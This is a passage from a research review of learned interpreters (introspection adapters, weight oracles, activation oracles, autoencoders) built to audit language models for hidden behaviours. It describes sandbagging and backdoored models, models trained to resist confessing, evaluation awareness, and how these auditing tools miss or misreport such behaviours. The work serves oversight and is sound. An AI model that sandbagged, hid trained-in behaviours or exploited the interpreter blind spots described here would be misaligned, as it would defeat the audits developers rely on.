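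The same arithmetic weakens the evidence on sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter mentioned sandbagging only 2.1 times as often for two real sandbaggers as for comparable models. If one model in 25 sandbags, one answer that mentions sandbagging raises the probability that the model sandbags from 4% to 8%. More answers about the same model would help less, because they tend to repeat the same mistake. The comparison models may also be the wrong baseline. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama fine-tunes to use as a control, and they point out that the two sandbaggers could share some irrelevant feature with the sandbagging models in the training set.

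There are too few frontier models to estimate what fraction have a given kind of hidden behaviour, so an auditor must guess this base rate to work out how likely a flagged model is to have the behaviour.

### Training settings

Someone else who fine-tunes a model will not use the same settings as the researchers who made the training networks. Boëlle and colleagues tested how much this matters, first with the hidden-topic models of Goel and colleagues. They trained introspection adapters on rank-1 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and applied them to fine-tunes with ranks up to 64. The average grade was 4.73 out of 5 at rank 1 and between 4.57 and 4.64 at the other ranks, so the mismatch lowered the average grade only slightly.

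They then made fine-tunes for 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. Here the rank of the training networks mattered far more than whether it matched the target's rank. Adapters trained on rank-1 fine-tunes scored about 3.9 whatever the target's rank, while those trained on rank 16 or 64 scored between 4.5 and 4.7. These scores are inflated, because the description of each test model's task also appeared in the adapter's training set. Although the test models had learned from new data, the adapter only had to recognise a task it had already seen described.

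Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs also made the adapters less accurate. Boëlle and colleagues could reduce this loss with WaXup, their method of blending the weights of two training models:

θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

For these tasks, they trained the adapter on both descriptions, weighting the two losses by λ and 1 − λ. The advantage over ordinary training grew as they added more training models. Blending also helped when the rank changed. On the hidden topics, it raised the grade by 0.03 at the rank used in training and by up to 0.10 at other ranks.

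Blending worked better than simpler ways of varying the training networks. Kühmichel and colleagues suggest that the easiest protection against a mismatch is sometimes to corrupt the simulated data on purpose, so that the network learns to tolerate errors. Adding random noise to the weights is a version of this, but it made almost no difference on the language tasks. With rank-16 fine-tunes, the grade was 4.64 without noise and at most 4.67 with it. Multiplying each fine-tune's whole weight change by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3 raised the grade to 4.80, and blending raised it to 4.87. Rescaling probably helped more than noise because real fine-tunes differ in how far training moved the weights, not by random noise.

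Blending raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a 31% relative improvement, but only to about 20%. The benefit also depended on how far the targets were from the training set. Half the AuditBench models had preference training that penalised confessions. Among these, blending added 7.3 points for models that had learned their behaviour from chat transcripts, but only 0.36 points for models that had learned it from invented documents. In the second group, even the ordinary adapter barely improved on having no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models are too unlike the training networks for any mixture of those networks to help. Blending recombines known behaviours and cannot produce a new kind. They expect larger changes in training, such as a move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, to remain difficult.

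### New kinds of behaviour

When Shenoy and colleagues tested a Qwen3-14B adapter on new behaviours from familiar categories, 64.4% of its reports were correct. On AuditBench, adapters of this type were correct only about 10% of the time. Part of the difference is because AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, but much of it is probably because their behaviours were unfamiliar to the adapters.

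Wrong answers about unfamiliar models often resemble descriptions of models in the training set. For the two sandbaggers, the adapter typically described a model that would get questions on some subject wrong unless the prompt contained a password. Every sandbagger in the training set behaved that way, but these two did not. The adapter apparently detected deliberate underperformance and described the only form it had been trained on. One of the two also had decoy habits, which the adapter often reported instead of the sandbagging.

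The adapter invents the most when the model has no special behaviour to find. Attached to the original Llama model, which had none of the trained-in behaviours, it mostly reported behaviours from the training set. All 682 fine-tunes in that set had a behaviour to report, so under the training distribution the probability that a model has none is zero. Even an interpreter with the lowest possible log loss would therefore always name one. Adding ordinary fine-tunes labelled "nothing unusual" would at least make the right answer possible. Shenoy and colleagues suggest better preference training, calibration or a way for the adapter to abstain.

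A frontier model may have many related behaviours instead of one. The closest test is by Shenoy and colleagues, who used a model from earlier work that exploits the biases of an automated grader. With their adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 known behaviours but not the aim behind them. Without the adapter, it reported only 2 over 100 questions. One of the 16 was a behaviour that the model had not learned directly but had picked up by generalising from the others. This is a success for an adapter trained to report one behaviour per model. The adapter had no training example in which dozens of behaviours served one purpose, though an auditor could perhaps guess the aim from the 16 reports.

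Behaviours that were already in the base model are harder to find than new ones. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, adapters reported them in 8–10% of answers, against 22–26% when the same behaviours were new. This is a serious limitation for frontier developers, who often worry about the new base model itself. The rate for a new base model may be even lower, because the researchers had fine-tuned these behaviours into the base, and behaviours that a model absorbs gradually from trillions of tokens may leave less distinct traces.

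Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle did better on unfamiliar models. It was trained only on harmless faults, but its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four types of backdoor. The best hand-made statistic did no better than chance on two of them, including a faint backdoor that the researchers trained with a fiftieth of the usual weight and that worked only 40–90% of the time. A cruder detector, the overall size of the weights, scored only 0.40 to 0.60 throughout.

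Someone who knew which backdoor to expect would do better with the statistic, but someone who didn't would prefer the oracle because its worst score is far higher. Kabra and colleagues cite Pitzalis and colleagues, who similarly found that detectors of poisoned LoRA adapters did much worse on kinds of attack missing from their training data. The oracle still does worst when the trigger is in the last position, and Kabra and colleagues suspect that it learned a rule about particular pathways rather than a general notion of a backdoor. Only the kind of fault was new in this test, since all the targets were tiny transformers of the same design.

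### Side effects and broad training

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that nobody intended. For example, training a model on ordinary customer-service conversations may also make it more willing to help with fraud. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* tested whether adapters can report such side effects, using the 213 public fine-tunes described earlier and their measured safety changes. The adapters had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as cyberattacks. The test models came from different owners than the training models, which prevented near-copies from appearing in both sets.

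A standard introspection adapter gave the right direction 71.6% of the time on new Qwen3-14B fine-tunes with familiar categories, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. When the categories were also new, such as copyright or political persuasion, the adapter's accuracy fell to 47.0%, slightly below the 48.4% for the constant answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the adapter scored 43.6% and the constant answer 51.0%.

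Accuracy understates the adapter's performance here, because always giving the same answer scores well when most models have barely changed. On macro-F1, which counts each of the three answers equally, the adapter beats the constant answer by 33.8 to 21.7 for Qwen and 36.7 to 22.5 for Gemma. The adapter had therefore learned something about which models had changed, but a user could not rely on its answer.

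The study's improved adapter, which processes the base model's output and the fine-tune's contribution separately, did better. On new models and categories, its accuracy was 56.3% for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, though the Gemma result is still less than one point above always giving the same answer. When the researchers added the two inputs together first, the score for stating both the direction and the size of the change fell by 15 points. These adapters had also trained on side effects, and an adapter trained only on planted behaviours would probably do worse.

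Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of narrow fine-tunes with those of their base models on the first few tokens of unrelated text. The difference alone revealed what the fine-tuning was about, and adding it to the model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces, which suggests they come from overfitting. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tunes may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

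This warning applies to much of the evidence on learned interpreters, because most of the targets were narrow fine-tunes. It applies less to Shenoy and colleagues' rare-quirk models, because 85–94% of the training examples for those models showed nothing unusual.

A mismatch between the target and the training networks is a bigger problem for the interpreters in *LoRAcles*, because they report only the most prominent changes. If a model was fine-tuned to have one secret, that secret is likely to be the most prominent change. But after the broad training that turns a base model into an assistant, the most prominent changes are traits such as politeness and a chat format, which the developer already knows about.

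### Full training, architecture and scale

There is a little evidence on targets whose weights have all changed. Goel and colleagues' adapter was trained on rank-1 changes but still gave useful answers about such models, though those models had learned only a narrow topic. At the other extreme, a natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. A frontier model's post-training probably lies between the two. It also includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, and none of the 682 fine-tunes in Shenoy and colleagues' collection were made that way.

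If the target's architecture gives its matrices different dimensions, the adapter does not fit and so cannot give a false answer. The risk is greater with a new base model that has the same dimensions. The adapter then fits and may give fluent answers, but its training gives no reason to believe them. Boëlle and colleagues describe their adapters as tied to one checkpoint as well as one architecture. If a developer retrains the same architecture from scratch, the new model therefore needs its own interpreter.

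Scale raises the same obstacle, since larger models usually have larger matrices. It is unknown how well an interpreter built from scratch for a much larger model would handle unfamiliar targets. Even for familiar targets, the evidence on size is mixed. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters improved steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the one with 14 billion parameters. On the language tasks, however, Boëlle and colleagues' standard adapters scored lower for Gemma 3 4B (4.42) than for the smaller Gemma 3 1B (4.64). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6, so interpreters of activations can work on a frontier model when they train on that model's own activations.

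In all these tests, the target models differ from the training networks either by accident or because they were trained against confessions and simple statistics. An interpreter could do much worse on a target that someone designed to mislead it.

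## How can one tell that a learned interpreter is wrong?

A learned interpreter's false answers are usually as fluent as its true ones, so an auditor needs another way to tell them apart. Statisticians have the same problem with amortized inference and use two kinds of check. One tests the inference network on simulated cases, where they know the answer. The other tests whether the real case resembles the simulated ones.

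### Calibration on simulated cases

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard version of the first check. For the thrown ball, one draws an angle from the prior, say 35 degrees, and simulates a throw. The network receives the distance and returns nine angles drawn from its posterior, and one counts how many are below 35. If the posterior is correct, the true angle is just another draw from it, so every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Over 1,000 throws, each count should come up about 100 times.

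When the check fails, the distribution of counts shows how the network is wrong. If the network is overconfident, its nine angles lie too close together, the true angle often falls outside all of them, and the counts pile up at 0 and 9. If it is underconfident, they pile up in the middle. The check requires hundreds of separate inferences. These are slow with Markov chain Monte Carlo, but Kühmichel and colleagues point out that they take almost no time with an amortized network.

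A network can pass this check and still be useless. Deistler and colleagues note that a network that ignores the distance and always returns the prior will pass, because the true angles also come from the prior. The same goes for interpreters. About 4% of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes are sandbagging models, so an interpreter that ignored the weights and gave every fine-tune a 4% chance of sandbagging would be perfectly calibrated on that collection.

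The check also averages over many cases, so errors in one region can cancel errors in another. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses the check on the real observation. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. One draws settings from the posterior for the real observation, simulates a new observation from each, infers the setting again from the real and new observations together, and compares the results with the original settings. This tests the network on settings that are plausible for the real observation, but the new observations still come from the same simulator.

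### Does the real case look typical?

Calibration on simulated cases can be perfect even when the real case is nothing like them. For example, a test using the light-wind simulator never includes the 30-metre throw in a gale.

The simplest remedy is to plot the simulated distances and see whether the real one falls among them. That doesn't work for an observation made of millions of numbers. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, instead compare the short summaries that the inference network computes on its way to an answer. During training, an extra loss term pushes the summaries of simulated cases towards a standard bell curve. Afterwards, the researchers measure how far the summaries of real cases, w, lie from those of simulated cases, z:

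MMD² = E[κ(z, z′)] + E[κ(w, w′)] − 2E[κ(z, w)]

Here κ is a similarity score that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and also 0.6 between them, the result is zero. If the between-group average is 0.1 instead, the result is 1.0. To set an alarm threshold, one repeats the calculation with simulated cases in place of the real ones and takes, for example, the value that only 5% of the repeats exceed.

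The test can miss a mismatch that the summaries don't capture. In one experiment, the network had to infer two averages, and two summary numbers were enough for that. But with only two, the test did not detect that the measurements were noisier than the simulator assumed. The test did detect the extra noise when the network used four summary numbers, although the mismatch also made that network's answers worse than it made the two-number network's. An interpreter that keeps only the information it needs to name a behaviour could also miss that a model is unusual in other ways.

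An auditor could apply this test to a suspect fine-tune by comparing its summary with those of the training networks. But Schmitt and colleagues warn that the test generally has little power when there are very few real cases. Although five were enough in their model of COVID-19 outbreaks, a frontier developer may have only one model to test. For natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the reconstruction error is a rough substitute.

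### Is the interpreter using its input?

Swapping the input reveals an interpreter that ignores the weights and answers from its prior, because its loss would stay the same. The interpreter of Qwen3-Coder adapters in *LoRAcle* passed this test. Its loss was 1.80 with the correct direction tokens, 2.49 with random ones, and 2.68 with another model's.

The result proves that the interpreter uses the weights, but not that its answers are true. An interpreter that always identified the subject of a fine-tune but always got the names wrong would also do much better with the right tokens. A stricter test would swap in the weights of another model fine-tuned on the same subject, so that identifying the subject would no longer help.

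In text inversion, an activation oracle reconstructs the target's text from the activation and answers from that text. The swap test does not catch this, because a different text gives a different activation. An oracle that works this way will fail on a model whose text hides what the model is doing.

Good test questions therefore have answers that are not in the text. Bauer and colleagues, for example, ask about reasoning that the target has not written yet. A secret word also works, because the target never writes it. Text inversion can then only produce a wrong answer, and some wrong answers do copy a word from the prompt.

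The most direct control is a second model that receives the full text but no activations. Bauer and colleagues trained one early in their project, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. If that result held on every task, an oracle would add little when monitoring a model whose text one can read. An oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or how two models differ on the same text.

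### How much confidence does an answer deserve?

An auditor would also like to know which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an oracle's answer. They used four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and target models that each hid one of 20 secret words. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question gave 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

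The calibration error in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Each range covers the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
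| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and one of the Qwen oracles was on average more confident when it was wrong. Scoring a list of candidates works best, and it also makes the answers more accurate. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability from the real word. On those samples, the oracle still ranked the real word first among the 20 candidates in a third to a half of cases, so its written answers left out information it had.

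Someone looking for an unknown behaviour has no list of candidates, so agreement among repeated answers is the safest choice. On a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6% of the time, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This kept 19.4% of answers, of which 94.3% were correct. Out of 1,000 questions, an auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, and discard about 280 other correct ones.

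Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be false. An introspection adapter attached to a model with no special behaviour tends to report behaviours from its training set, and it could well report the same one ten times. The calibration figures come from models that hide a single word. Like simulation-based calibration, they describe average performance on one kind of case and may not hold for a frontier model.

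### Missing from the activation or left unsaid?

When an oracle fails to mention something, the information may be missing from the activation, or it may be present but left out of the oracle's answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes these cases by comparing two oracles. An oracle trained on a model with a secret word often failed to name the word, but an oracle trained on the base model could read it from the same kind of activations, which shows that the activations contained the word.

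A linear probe could still find the word in the failing oracle's own activations at layer 33, but the word often ranked poorly when the researchers converted those activations into next-word scores. They then switched off the oracle's training in one block of layers at a time, and the word's probability recovered most when they did this in layers 18 to 23. This experiment is the best evidence that the training suppressed a word the oracle had received, because it changed the oracle instead of only measuring it.

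The blind spot is also in the oracle, not the target. The researchers trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. These oracles were often confident when they chose the wrong word, so a confidence score would not have exposed the problem.

An auditor who doesn't know the secret cannot train a probe for it. Comparing several interpreters trained on different networks is more practical, and in the two-word case it would have revealed both words. The comparison won't help if all the interpreters fail in the same way, which is likely when they share a training recipe. The experiments also cover only one base model, five words and one type of secret.

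### How far reconstruction prevents invention

Requiring a second model to rebuild the activation from an NLA's explanation is, in practice, a weak safeguard against false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about the text Opus was processing. The NLA made false claims at what they call a substantial rate, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

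Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such a claim still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so it earns some reward. Deleting claims one at a time confirmed this. On average, reconstruction got worse by the most when a true claim was deleted, by less when the claim was false but related, and by the least when it was unrelated. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

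Two rules of thumb work better. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears only once. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. These changes reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

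All these results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors mostly care about claims about what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows how often those are false. They could be less reliable, since there is no text to compare them with. An NLA has one advantage over an oracle here because it receives no question. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer.

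### Testing the answer on the target

The strongest check is to test the interpreter's answer on the target model. Often a few prompts are enough. If an introspection adapter reports that a model plays down fire risks, the auditor can ask the model and its base model about fire safety and compare the replies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed a lead of this kind when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the message reached the word "vodka", the obvious cue. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, and later found such examples in the training data. An auditor without access to that data could have tested the changed prompt but could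 not have looked for the examples.

An auditor can test an interpreter's claims about what a model believes by changing the circumstances and checking whether the interpreter's reports change accordingly. The same team used an NLA to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic usually lowered the rate of detected suspicion, and did not raise it on any of the eleven evaluations. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried. These results show that the reports track something real, but not that the rates are accurate. In one blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

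Intervening on activations can show whether the model acts on what the interpreter found. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, converted the edit into a vector and added it to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce in the public version of the model.

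An interpreter can describe an activation correctly and still be wrong about what causes the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Fifteen SAE features each responded strongly to one name. With all fifteen disabled, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, and the most selective features tended to have the weakest effects. An oracle that reported one of these features would have described the activation correctly but explained little about the model's answer.

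A failed intervention does not refute an interpreter's answer either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation in Opus 4.6 outright with one rebuilt from an edited explanation, the rhyme in the model's poem did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they intervened at the layer in which earlier research had located the model's planning.

These tests bring back some of the work that amortization was supposed to remove, because someone has to repeat them for every target and every claim. Prompting takes the least work. Tracing a circuit requires a transcoder for the target or some other set of readable units. Deistler and colleagues describe a further check, which is to run the simulator with the inferred settings and compare the output with the real observation. For a fine-tuned model, that would mean training a new model to have the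 reported behaviour and comparing the two.

Still, testing one stated hypothesis takes far less work than searching for an unknown behaviour, and a good filter reduces the number of tests. On the secret-word task, an auditor who tested every answer would need more than two tests for each correct finding. An auditor who tested only the answers that passed the agreement filter would need barely more than one, but would miss the correct answers that the filter discards.

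## How many networks and how much computing does each approach need?

A shared interpreter takes the most work before it is used on its first target, although an auditor still has to check its answers on every target. An interpreter of whole networks has to learn from a collection of networks, each of which is only one training example. Someone who needs a thousand fine-tunes with known behaviours usually has to make them, whereas image classifiers can learn from millions of existing photographs.

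| Interpreter | Training networks | Weights in the base or target | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Up to 682 fine-tunes | 70 billion | Behaviours trained in on purpose |
| Hidden-topic adapter | 4,660 fine-tunes | 1 to 8 billion | Topics chosen in advance |
| News adapter | 8,760 fine-tunes | 4 billion | Headlines chosen in advance |
| LoRAcles | Up to 100,000 LoRA adapters | 14 or 70 billion | Questions about training documents |
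| Weight oracle | About 4,400 tiny transformers | 2,000 | Faults built in on purpose |
| Activation oracle | One model | 8 to 70 billion | Text, and questions about text |

### What the training networks cost

The number of networks is a poor guide to how much computing they require. While training their weight oracle, Kabra and colleagues kept a pool of 60 transformers and replaced part of it every 100 steps, using about 4,400 in total. Together these contain roughly 9 million weights, about one eight-thousandth as many as a single copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Making more of them would be easy, but feeding raw weights into a language model takes a prohibitive amount of computing beyond a few million parameters.

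Small fine-tunes of real language models are also cheap. Goel and colleagues trained fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B on one H100, eight at a time with shared base weights, using an average of 42.3 seconds of GPU time per fine-tune. At $2 an hour, each costs about two cents, so 4,660 of them take 55 hours and cost about $110. The news fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B took only 3.7 seconds each, so all 8,760 took nine hours and cost about $18. That is much less than the $120 that Goel and colleagues paid for a commercial language model to write the news stories.

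Each hidden-topic fine-tune was trained on only 270 questions and answers. Shenoy and colleagues used a base model nearly nine times as large and up to 10,000 examples per fine-tune. They do not report a total in GPU-hours.

Training an activation oracle doesn't require making other networks, because the oracle learns from text run through a single model. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B (the H200 is a similar chip with more memory). At these rates, one H100-hour is enough to train a Qwen3-8B oracle on about 100,000 examples or to make about 85 hidden-topic fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B. But the oracle's examples all come from one network, so it can't learn from them how networks differ.

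### Is it better to add more networks or more kinds of network?

Goel and colleagues measured how the number of training networks affects accuracy by training hidden-topic adapters for Qwen3-4B on collections of different sizes.

| Training fine-tunes | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1.60 |
| 72 | 3.24 |
| 291 | 4.17 |
| 1,165 | 4.73 |
| 2,330 | 4.55 |
| 4,660 | 4.78 |

The first thousand fine-tunes produced nearly all of the improvement. Going from 1,165 to 4,660 raised the score by 0.05, but the score dropped by more than that at 2,330, so the gain could easily be noise. The score also measures only how well the adapter finds more topics of the same kind. Even after training on the full collection, the adapter was useless at naming news headlines.

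Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of behaviour categories instead. Their Qwen3-14B adapters correctly reported 20.5% of new behaviours from the categories in the training set when trained on one category, and 64.4% when trained on seven. Each result for fewer than seven categories is an average over seven adapters trained on different combinations, so it does not depend on one particular choice of categories. On AuditBench, whose behaviours are less familiar, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off.

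Each added category also brought up to 100 more fine-tunes, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Shenoy and colleagues came closer in another experiment, which kept all eight categories but trained Llama 3.3 70B adapters on fewer behaviours from each. With 40% of the behaviours, or roughly 270 fine-tunes, the adapter kept all of its performance on AuditBench and most of it on familiar categories. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, cutting training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the verbalization rate by only 6%. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore spread fine-tunes across many categories, with only a few in each, although the levelling off on AuditBench suggests that adding similar categories eventually stops helping too.

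Variety in the training data also helped activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues added three training tasks one at a time and compared the results across twelve combinations of model and evaluation. Training on all three tasks together gave the highest score in ten of the twelve.

*LoRAcles* reports smooth improvement up to 100,000 adapters, the largest collection so far, and adds that the method may need refinement to scale further. An earlier sweep on Qwen3-14B was less smooth. The model card *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* gives the share of correct answers on AuditBench as 4.8% with 2,500 training adapters, 8.3% with 5,000, 7.1% with 7,500, 8.9% with 10,000 and 9.8% with 25,000. The card calls this "cleanly monotonic", but the score fell between 5,000 and 7,500 adapters. Overall, the score roughly doubled with ten times as many adapters. The 25,000-adapter run may understate the benefit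 of more adapters, because it made half as many training updates per adapter as the others.

Shenoy and colleagues got about the same score, 10.0%, from the same base model with at most 500 fine-tunes. The comparison is rough because each project ran its own evaluations, but it suggests that one fine-tune with a deliberately chosen behaviour can teach an interpreter as much about hidden behaviours as dozens of adapters trained on ordinary documents. The document adapters may still be the better choice, because nobody has to invent a behaviour for each one.

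Larger models also gave better results. Shenoy and colleagues measured a rise from 37.7% to 77.3% across the Qwen3 models, and they consider their larger base model the most important reason their adapters generalise better than those of Goel and colleagues. On an easy task, the improvement stops at a smaller model size. The hidden-topic adapters scored 4.29 on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 4.76 with 4 billion and 4.71 with 8 billion.

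A larger interpreter can perform worse if the model it interprets stays the same size. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small adapters that help a model describe vectors from its own activations. Two of these adapters were trained on Wikipedia data and never on features from a sparse autoencoder. In two tests on such features, the simpler adapter scored 39.3% and 47.0%. The more flexible one scored 22.1% and 32.0%, although it had done best on data like its training set.

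### What each source of labels leaves out

Shenoy and colleagues trained most of their fine-tunes on responses that the base model gave when prompted to show a behaviour, and labelled each of these fine-tunes with that behaviour. This method only covers behaviours that somebody thought of and that the base model can already show when prompted. It can't cover a habit that emerges only after long reinforcement learning and that no prompt would produce.

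Labels from documents avoid that limit but describe subject matter more than behaviour. In the dataset published with *LoRAcles*, each adapter learned from 1 to 22 documents, and there are eight types of question about those documents. An interpreter trained on these labels may learn to report that a model was trained on documents about asthma without learning to report that the model now flatters people with asthma.

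Developers can correct some of this bias with a smaller second collection. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder further trained an interpreter, first trained on documents, on 1,130 adapters for language tasks, with four questions about each. The average loss per token on validation examples fell from 4.09 to 1.32, making each token of the correct answer about 16 times as likely on average. Some of that gain may come from learning how the new answers are phrased rather than from reading the weights better.

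Compiled programs introduce bias through the networks rather than the labels, because compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Goel and colleagues point out that a major purpose of Tracr and a newer compiler, ALTA, is to test interpretability methods, which is less demanding than training an interpreter for ordinary networks.

Labels can also come from another interpretability method. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* used machine-written descriptions of SAE features to train an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B. A description succeeds if the feature becomes active on text written to fit it. The adapter's descriptions succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the descriptions it had trained on and 60.4% for paraphrases of them. An interpreter can therefore be better than its labels, probably because random errors in the labels partly cancel out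 over a large collection. Recurring errors would not cancel out. If the labelling method always missed triggers, for example, the interpreter would learn to miss them too.

### The break-even number of targets

Suppose per-model analysis costs c_model for each target. Analysing n targets then costs n × c_model. A shared interpreter costs C_train once, including the cost of making its training networks, and c_use for each target. The two approaches cost the same when

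n × c_model = C_train + n × c_use

Solving for n gives the break-even number of targets:

n = C_train / (c_model − c_use)

The numerator is the computing used up front to build the shared interpreter, and the denominator is the computing saved on each target network. If applying the shared interpreter to a target takes as much computing as the per-model method, the saving is zero, and no number of targets will make up for the initial computing.

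The image explainer in *Learn to Rank* provides a published example, though its "targets" are images given to one classifier rather than different networks. Training took about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, and each explanation takes 0.016 seconds. The slowest rival, which optimises each explanation separately, takes 13.645 seconds. The break-even number is therefore

16,200 / (13.645 − 0.016) ≈ 1,190 images

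Two faster methods take 1.167 and 0.860 seconds per explanation, which raises the break-even number of explanations to about 14,070 and 19,190. These figures use elapsed time, but training used four GPUs and each explanation uses one, so counting GPU time makes all three numbers four times as high. A shorter training run of about two hours lowered the quality slightly and cut the elapsed-time numbers by more than half, to between 530 and 8,530.

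A fourth competing method takes 0.006 seconds per image, so the trained explainer never saves time compared with it. The explainer may still be worth using because its explanations are better. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.40 for the faster method, on a metric based on how the classifier's confidence changes when one adds or removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest.

An interpreter may also need some adjustment to each target. If that costs c_adapt, the formula becomes

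n = C_train / (c_model − c_use − c_adapt)

*Learn to Rank* has an optional adjustment of this kind, which runs three extra training steps on the image being explained. It raises the time per explanation from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds. The break-even number rises only from 1,190 to 1,240 against the slowest competing method, but from 19,190 to 51,760 against the one that takes 0.860 seconds. The extra steps also raise the explainer's quality score from 0.47 to 0.53, which moves it from below to above the best competing method's score of 0.50.

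Quality matters more when a mistake is expensive, as when an auditor approves a model with a dangerous hidden behaviour. Let e_shared and e_model be the two methods' error rates, and let L be the cost of one error. The full formula is

n = C_train / [c_model − c_use − c_adapt − L(e_shared − e_model)]

The last term reduces the saving on each target if the shared interpreter makes more errors than the per-model method, and increases it if the shared interpreter makes fewer.

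### A frontier developer's costs

No frontier developer has published the figures needed to apply this formula, but a rough estimate is possible for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as Qwen3-8B. If fine-tuning compute grows in proportion to model size, a fine-tune with 270 examples would take about 4.1 H100-hours, and 682 of them would cost about $5,600. With 10,000 examples each, as in Shenoy and colleagues' rare-quirk models, the 682 fine-tunes would take roughly 104,000 H100-hours and cost about $210,000. These estimates may be too high for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, or too low because they leave out salaries, the interpreter's own training and the inefficiency of spreading such a large model over dozens of chips.

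A company that trains frontier models can afford $210,000, but it can't afford several hundred training networks that resemble its real product, because repeating even a fraction of a frontier model's reinforcement learning hundreds of times would be far more expensive than fitting small adapters. Blending the weights of existing fine-tunes supplies extra training networks at almost no cost, but these wouldn't resemble the product either. The affordable training networks are narrow fine-tunes, and relying on them to save money may lead to more errors.

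The next table shows how much the errors matter. All of its figures are assumptions. Training the interpreter costs $200,000, a per-model analysis costs $10,000, and using the interpreter costs $2,000 per target, most of it for testing the reported behaviours on the target. Each row adds to the costs in the row above, except the last, which only changes the price of a missed behaviour.

| Costs included | Saving per target | Break-even number |
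|---|---|---|
| Training and use | $8,000 | 25 |
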